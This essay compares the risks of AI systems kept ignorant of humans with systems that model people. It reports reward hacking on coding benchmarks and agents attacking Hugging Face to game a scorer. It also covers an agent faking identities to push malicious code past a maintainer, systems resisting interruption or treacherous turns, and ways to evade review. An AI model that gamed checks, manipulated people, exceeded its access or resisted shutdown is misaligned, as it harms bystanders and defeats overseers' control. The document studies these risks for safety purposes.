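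A human inspector has another advantage over the program. After rejecting 40 dirty plants in a row, she would probably ask the company what was going on. A designer that could predict her decisions well enough could avoid alerting her by testing the 500 drawings against its predictions and submitting only the one it expected her to approve. A designer that doesn't know about people has to submit its failed attempts to the real check, where somebody can see them.

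### Harm that is systematic but aimed at nobody

A plant design that openly shows gas being vented on its first sheet is a case of harm by omission, which is systematic but not aimed at anyone. It doesn't fit the definition of an accidental failure well, because the designer will draw the same thing whenever the price of acid is low. It doesn't fit the definition of an adversarial failure well either, because nothing has selected the design for getting past a check.

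Greater capability reduces accidents, but not harms left out of the optimizer's objective. A better smelter designer judges slag correctly and stops drawing thin linings, but it does not start capturing sulphur dioxide, because ignoring the gas was never an error by its own objective. It also gets better at finding savings, including those that harm the neighbours. Running the designer ten times and taking the majority answer would remove most of the thin linings but would not reduce the sulphur dioxide.

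Harm by omission is at least easy to see at first. It can become adversarial if the inspector rejects the plants that vent openly and the company keeps searching among the rest.

### Measuring how much of a model's error is scatter

One study has tried to measure whether AI errors become more systematic or more random as models improve. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report work from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

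Error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results scatter around their own average. A model that picks the same wrong answer 30 times has only bias. The researchers call variance divided by total error "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when all the error is bias, to 1, when all of it is variance. They compare failures that come mostly from variance to industrial accidents, and failures that come mostly from bias to the pursuit of a wrong goal.

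The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repaired real software in the SWE-bench tasks, and answered questions such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about disconnection almost every time.

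On all these tasks, errors became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question that were longer and shorter than the median. Errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent, although those attempts succeeded about as often. The comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that a long chain of reasoning makes more wrong answers look defensible to any reasoner.

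The effect of model size is less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call the rise noisy. They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but a larger share of their remaining error was inconsistent. This suggests that they learned the goal faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

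#### What the ratio leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the ratio doesn't measure danger. A model with tiny variance and even smaller bias would be almost perfectly "incoherent" while hardly ever making a mistake. He adds that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

The study's formula for SWE-bench supports his objection. Each repair has to pass a set of automated tests. For any one test, the formula gives the results below.

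| Share of runs that pass the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

The better model has an eighth of the error and less scatter, yet its incoherence is more than four times as high. For a single test, incoherence always equals the share of runs that pass, so it can rise with capability just because the model makes fewer errors. The finding about long attempts does not have this problem, because the success rates were similar.

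A commenter who appears to be one of the researchers accepts part of this criticism, saying that the study measured only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to the next and that some of the writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. The researchers now describe the link between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent in their blog post. Hägele and colleagues call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

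The experiments barely tested harm by omission. Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into how far a model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what people intended. They believe their tasks had little of the second kind. They worry that it would come to dominate when an objective is badly specified, because greater capability would shrink the other sources of error. The copper designer follows this pattern when it stops misjudging slag but keeps venting gas.

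Adversarial failures could not have appeared as errors. SWE-bench counts a repair as correct if it passes the automated tests, so a program that exploits the tests to pass without fixing the bug adds nothing to bias or variance. Measuring these failures requires a way to distinguish real successes from those that only pass the check.

### When a better optimizer gets a worse result

Early experiments compared an optimizer's proxy objective with what its designers wanted. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies for reinforcement learners in four simulations: traffic, a response to Covid-19, insulin for a diabetic patient, and a video game. They varied the learners' capability, mainly by changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

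In one traffic simulation, a learner controls cars joining a motorway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there, which can raise the average speed. Suppose ten cars on the motorway and one joining it all travel at 20 metres per second during a merge. If the joining car stays stopped instead, its passenger never arrives, but the other ten cars can travel at 25 metres per second, and the average rises to 250 ÷ 11 = 22.7.

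The learner received only the positions and speeds of its own cars and neighbouring cars. It stranded its passengers while having no representation of them, so this is harm by omission. The harm appeared only once the network was large enough to find the behaviour that caused it.

As capability grew, performance on the designers' intended goal fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell suddenly, with little warning in the behaviour of smaller networks. The other proxies did less damage. For example, when the game rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, larger networks flew better and also earned more of the game's ordinary points.

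Gao and colleagues found a related pattern in 2022 with reward models, which score a system's output in place of a human rater. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress* (2026) summarises their result as showing that optimizing against a reward model beyond a certain point lowers the true reward. The reward model is a check, so an output that scores well by exploiting the model's mistakes is an adversarial failure.

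*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models with between 0.6 and 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one altered to exploit the reward model. On average, they preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. The largest model did worse than several much smaller ones on most kinds of alteration, so size alone had not made it harder to fool.

### Newer models and the tests they pass

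Language models that write software provide a more recent test, because they often have to pass automated checks. A model can sometimes pass a check without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. The results are mixed.

*EvilGenie* (2025) reports that among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking fell as the models solved more problems, but it does not rule out that the behaviour has moved to harder tasks. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. Strong and weak models both passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden tests, but even the best models did worse on them. Part of that gap must be ordinary incompetence, since a weak model can fail a hidden test without exploiting anything.

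Training seems to matter at least as much as capability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models never exploited the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9 percent of its runs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3, which developers turned into R1-Zero through reinforcement learning, had a rate of only 0.6 percent on the same benchmark. It does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found across 21 text games that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

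Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) report the largest swings in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The Scale AI team used language models to judge 3,810 attempts that had passed various benchmarks. A pass counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation or misrepresented its work in a way relevant to its score. For each model, the team counted the SWE-Bench Pro programming tasks on which at least one passing attempt was a violation.

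| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 12 of 49 tasks (24%) | Fable 5: 36 of 49 (73%) | Fable 5.1: 4 of 36 (11%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2 of 104 (2%) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 71 of 104 (68%) | GPT-6 Astra: 0 of 96 (0%) |

Until the latest releases, the selection arithmetic seemed to explain this pattern, with more capable agents finding more ways past the same checks. The rates then fell sharply. Part of the drop comes from counting only passed tasks, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it and no longer be counted. But that doesn't explain the whole drop, since Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67 percent on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. Zero violations in 96 tasks also doesn't rule out a low true rate, since a model with a true rate of 3 percent would produce that result about one time in 20.

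Luo and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive because the conditions differed between models, so the comparisons don't establish what caused the fall. The fall does show that a later model need not exploit a check more often than an earlier one. A more capable system has more ways to get past a check, but how often it uses them also depends on what its training rewarded. The published figures would look much the same, though, if training had only taught the models to exploit checks in ways the judges miss.

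### Two incidents in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked and harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the attack for the evaluation organisation METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test they were taking was scored.

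The agents harmed the company as a by-product of trying to pass, as in harm by omission, but their cheating was also adversarial because they were trying to get past an automated scorer. They went to great lengths to satisfy a check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. Unlike a trial-and-error search, which responds only to checks it has encountered, an agent that plans can respond to a check it merely expects.

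Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary with the same title that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a different kind of incident in its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent created false identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. This was harm by manipulation, or an attempt at it, and also an adversarial failure, because the false identities served only to get the code past a person's review. The manipulation required a model of people, including some idea of what makes a volunteer give in.

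AISI had run the test 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. These figures are poor estimates of how often such actions occur, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible within the rules, though agents took unsanctioned actions in other runs without this problem. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and found no evidence of lasting damage.

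Every system in both incidents was a language model and therefore had a model of humans, so neither incident shows what a system unaware of people would do. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, since most of it was directed at software and a scoring program. AISI says that nobody told its agent to deceive, and that the agent did so because it kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. Without a model of humans, the agent could not have invented the false identities, but it would still have had a reason to keep looking.

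## Which harm dominates as capability grows

An agent that keeps looking for ways to finish a task may eventually come across people, even if its developers never told it about them. Shah argued in his 2021 debate with Garrabrant that leaving out human models makes a moderately capable system safer. But he said he would be far more afraid of an extremely capable system built that way than of one trained with human guidance.

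### Shah's argument and Garrabrant's replies

Shah was concerned about a treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to win and then acts against its operators. A system that is somewhat smarter than people but knows only physics would probably fail at this, because it could not predict what its operators would do.

At the highest levels of capability, the same system might not stay ignorant of humans. If it has goals, it will probably seek more resources. To get them, it has to learn about the world outside its training problems, which includes people. It could then study people very quickly and carry out a treacherous turn after all. A system trained with human guidance would be just as able to do this, but its developers could at least hope they had taught it to do what its operators want.

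The argument implies that a copper designer with its own machinery would first cause harm by omission. It would drive excavators onto farmland before it knew that anybody farmed there. The farmers' reaction would then be its first good evidence about people, since regular power cuts reveal very little about what anyone believes. Until then, the designer would know almost nothing about the farmers, even though they knew about it. The length of this period matters a great deal, but Shah assumed without giving a reason that it would be short. He also hedged the argument's first step, saying that it is reasonable to worry that such a system has goals, but perhaps not to assume that it does.

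Garrabrant did not dispute the argument, and replied that he didn't want anyone to run such systems forever, because somebody eventually has to bring human values into the future. People would use an ignorant system to get some technology and then move on to something else. His example, which he called silly, was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run a huge number of simulated people who consult one another. Shah agreed that nobody needs a system with the greatest possible intelligence, and he was content to put the problem off.

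The example of taking Jupiter apart makes the reply look weaker than it is. A machine that can do that is presumably well past the level of capability at which Shah starts to worry, and both men admitted they had no good way to place such abilities on a scale. A brain scanner alone might require much less capability. But a listener at the debate doubted that new technology would help enough, because whoever gained power through it would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

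Garrabrant also replied that the two approaches carry different risks. The risk without human guidance is reasoning that nobody can follow, and the risk with it is manipulation that nobody can detect. He did not think anyone could compare these directly, and he wanted researchers to study both, partly because the less familiar risk might be lower than it looks. Shah thought that the approach with human guidance was more than a hundred times as likely to work. That estimate covers the whole plan, including whether a system ignorant of humans would be useful enough, so it does not measure how many people each system would hurt.

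### What STEM AI leaves to other systems

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reached a similar view about the limit of capability in 2020. He thought the best possible STEM AIs would probably seek things like resources and so come into conflict with people. He thought a STEM AI built in practice might still be safe if its developers prevented such goals from forming during training. He expected the lack of human models to help, because modelling an agent may make a system more likely to become an agent itself.

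Hubinger thought that a system whose own computation keeps to science could still create another system whose computation does not, so checking only the first system would not be enough. For example, a copper designer that needed a better furnace controller might write a learning program, which might then learn about the staff. He suggested preventing STEM AI from running any search for plans of its own, or giving it goals that concern only its current answer. Either measure would also restrain a system that knew about people, which means much of the safety in his version comes from limiting goals.

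He also considered what people would do with the results. STEM AI's inventions might be worth more than anything else AI could produce, and could give its owners enough of a lead to invest heavily in making other AI safe. But STEM AI could not help with that work directly, because working out how to make a machine do what people want requires thinking about people. If it designed much faster chips, it would make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control. This could happen even if STEM AI only answered questions.

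### Bodies without minds

A machine that knew about human bodies but nothing about human minds could avoid some of the harm to bystanders. Yudkowsky proposed a similar machine, which he called a behaviorist genie. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI safety website Arbital, defines it as an AI that may not model minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that it could still understand matter well enough to invent and deploy nanotechnology.

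The restriction is meant to keep the AI from deceiving its programmers, simulating people in enough detail that the simulated people suffer, or reasoning about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. It would also make it harder for the AI to improve itself. Yudkowsky did not think this was enough, because developers would still have to solve most of the other problems of building an AI that follows commands safely and accepts correction.

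The developers would need a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a person, or to model things that people partly affect. For a copper plant, those things include fuel prices, traffic and the 5 p.m. power cuts. Arbital discusses leaving the approvals to human monitors, but raises the concern that an AI might try to open a new area of human modelling every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day. If each took a minute to check, the company would need 180 people working eight-hour shifts.

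In a comment on Arbital, Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would give up so much usefulness for safety, or that the restriction would make the problem much easier. If developers had an AI more or less under control and it became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign that something was already deeply wrong. This is a strong objection to relying on ignorance as the main protection. It is a weaker objection to using the restriction as an alarm, which is most useful when overseers are unsure whether their control works.

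Knowing about bodies would help in some cases. If the copper designer were penalized for crushing people or damaging their lungs, it would have a reason to capture sulphur dioxide. It would still have no reason to leave the town its electricity unless its developers worked out how cold houses harm bodies and penalized that too. Harms that leave the body intact, such as taking a farmer's land, would remain outside the objective. A heavy enough penalty for injuries could even give it a reason to lock people indoors, where machinery can't hit them.

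The operator who presses the stop button is also a moving body, so a designer that predicted where she walks could lock the control room before she arrived, without hurting her or knowing why she was coming.

Behaviourism, which gives the proposal its name, shows another gap in it. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist most associated with the approach, trained pigeons by rewarding what they did, without any account of what they thought. A machine that learned which events make people approach or leave could steer them in the same way. This crude manipulation would not produce a convincing false report, but it might be enough to empty a building.

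### Knowing people without pursuing anything

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that is nearly the reverse of STEM AI. It may learn as much about people as the data allow but is not supposed to pursue goals, so it could predict how a liar behaves without having any reason to lie. It would form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities.

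In the Scientist AI proposal, how far a system can act as an agent depends on its intelligence, its pursuit of goals, and the range of actions open to it. For example, a brilliant person who is completely paralyzed may be unable to change anything. Withholding knowledge of people reduces only one part of intelligence, whereas Scientist AI is meant to remove the pursuit of goals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI a bet that growing capability can go into better explanations instead of open-ended agency.

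Bengio and colleagues also expect more computing power to make agents more dangerous but Scientist AI safer. A more powerful agent finds more ways to escape control and can do more damage once it has. Scientist AI's training would have a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation would bring the system closer to them. The guarantee holds only with unlimited computation, so it does not establish how safe a system with a realistic amount would be.

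In September 2026, Lu and Bengio explained in *AI Safety* how the training avoids rewarding influence. The predictor's score depends on how well it matches the evidence, not on the effects its predictions have after deployment, so it gains nothing by frightening people into making a forecast come true. Developers would also label claims as claims. If a company announced that its product was safe, the training data would record that the company said so and leave open whether it was true.

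*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from a team led by Bengio, develops this into a mathematical safety case with a bound and the assumptions behind it. The case is a theorem about a design rather than evidence from a working system of that kind.

*The Scientist AI*, an essay from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, compares the system's lack of preferences to gravity, which pulls an apple down the same way no matter who is asleep under the tree. The comparison fits, but a person's actions can still make such a system harmful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and reporting the results.

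They would also use it to check the plans of other AIs. A copper designer could propose a plant, and the predictor could estimate how many people the gas would make ill, which STEM AI could not do. The designer would not need a model of people, because the predictor would have one. But somebody would still have to ask about illness, and a designer that submitted thousands of plants could find one whose harm the predictor underestimates.

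### Three stages compared

The table compares a system whose developers withheld knowledge of people with one that has had that knowledge from the start. The ratings are judgements, and the kind of support for each is in italics.

| Stage | Harm | System kept ignorant of people | System that knows about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both only produce output, and people decide what to build | Omission | Moderate: the design leaves people out, but a reader can correct it. *Argument* | Low to moderate: it can point out who would suffer. *Data from conversations* |
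| | Manipulation | Low, though retraining on people's approval can select misleading designs. *Data from simple systems* | High: its arguments move opinion more than experts' do. *Data* |
| | Resisted interruption | Low: it expects nothing to stop its work. *Argument* | Low to moderate: it would have to work through its readers. *Argument* |
| Both act in the physical world, and the ignorant system is still unaware of people | Omission | High: it gains by taking what people need. *Theorem that it takes something, argument about how much* | Low if it is built to protect people, high if not. *Data from robotaxis and 2026 incidents* |
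| | Manipulation | Low: it cannot predict beliefs. *Argument* | High: an agent has tried it on a real person. *Data from one set of tests* |
| | Resisted interruption | Moderate to high: some learners disable a switch that lowers their reward. *Data from small test worlds* | Low to high: it gains by deferring if it is unsure what people want and they choose well. *Theorem* |
| Both can infer what people do and think | Omission | High: learning about people does not put them in its objective. *Argument* | Depends on its objective. *Argument* |
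| | Manipulation | High, and nobody has tested for it. *Argument* | High, but developers have had time to test for it. *Argument* |
| | Resisted interruption | High: it can anticipate the operators' next attempt. *Argument* | High unless it accepts correction. *Argument* |

While people decide what to build, an informed system is dangerous mainly because it could manipulate them, and an ignorant one mainly because it could fail to take them into account. People can deal with that omission fairly easily at this stage, so the ignorant system looks safer. Once both systems can act in the physical world, the omission becomes much more serious, and the informed system is safer if its developers have succeeded in making it take people into account.

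That condition matters because knowing about people does not prevent harm by omission. Lu and Bengio describe a personal assistant that, without being asked, cancelled a stranger's booking to move its user up a waiting list. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations that they took to be part of a simulation. One older model carried on after concluding that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. A system that did not know about other people would have had no reason to treat a real target differently from a simulated one.

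Once both systems can infer that people exist, omission and manipulation are no longer separate harms to rank. A system that began ignorant of people and then discovers farmers on its land still doesn't value them. Its objective now gives it a reason to reassure them, so that they leave its power line alone, and its new knowledge lets it do so. This is the stage Shah feared, and there is no direct evidence about it, because nobody has built a very capable system that began without any knowledge of people.

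### What moves the crossover

There is no fixed level of intelligence at which an ignorant system becomes more dangerous than an informed one. Much depends on whether people review the system's plans before it acts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of an ignorant system's plans would seriously harm someone, compared with 10 percent of an informed system's, because developers trained the informed one to consider people. Reviewers catch 95 percent of the ignorant system's harmful plans but only 60 percent of the informed system's, because the informed system is better at making a plan look harmless. Without review, the ignorant system would cause serious harm more often, but with review, 1.5 percent of its plans would be harmful and get through, compared with 4 percent of the informed system's.

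If people review every plan, 1.5 percent of the ignorant system's plans get through and do harm, compared with 4 percent of the informed system's. If they review none, the figures are 30 and 10 percent. The two systems are equally dangerous when people review about 89 percent of plans, so leaving about 11 percent unreviewed is enough to cancel the advantage of ignorance. If the training failed and left the informed system indifferent to people, it would also produce harmful plans 30 percent of the time, and the ignorant system would be safer at any level of review.

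Physical reach matters because a machine can also affect the world through people. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI confined to an isolated computer can still act through its operators. Ignorance of humans largely prevents this, so it is most valuable when the machine has no other way to act. It is much less valuable if a company gives the machine excavators. Excavators with cameras would also supply the evidence about people that the developers had tried to leave out.

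A bounded task limits what the machine gains from more land or power. If the company wants one plant that makes a set amount of copper, the machine designing it has no use for most of the farmland. A machine told to make as much copper as possible can always use more land. Bengio and colleagues list similar ways to restrain an agent, such as allowing it fewer kinds of action and letting it plan only a short way ahead. These limits work whether or not the agent knows about people.

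A designer is also less likely to learn about people during a short task. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance each month of working out enough about people to predict what they believe. Over a week, the chance is about half a percent. Over three years it is 52 percent, and the monthly chance would probably rise as the designer gathered clues. A company that relied on the designer's ignorance for safety would do better to order a single plant and then shut the designer down than to leave it in charge of a copper industry.
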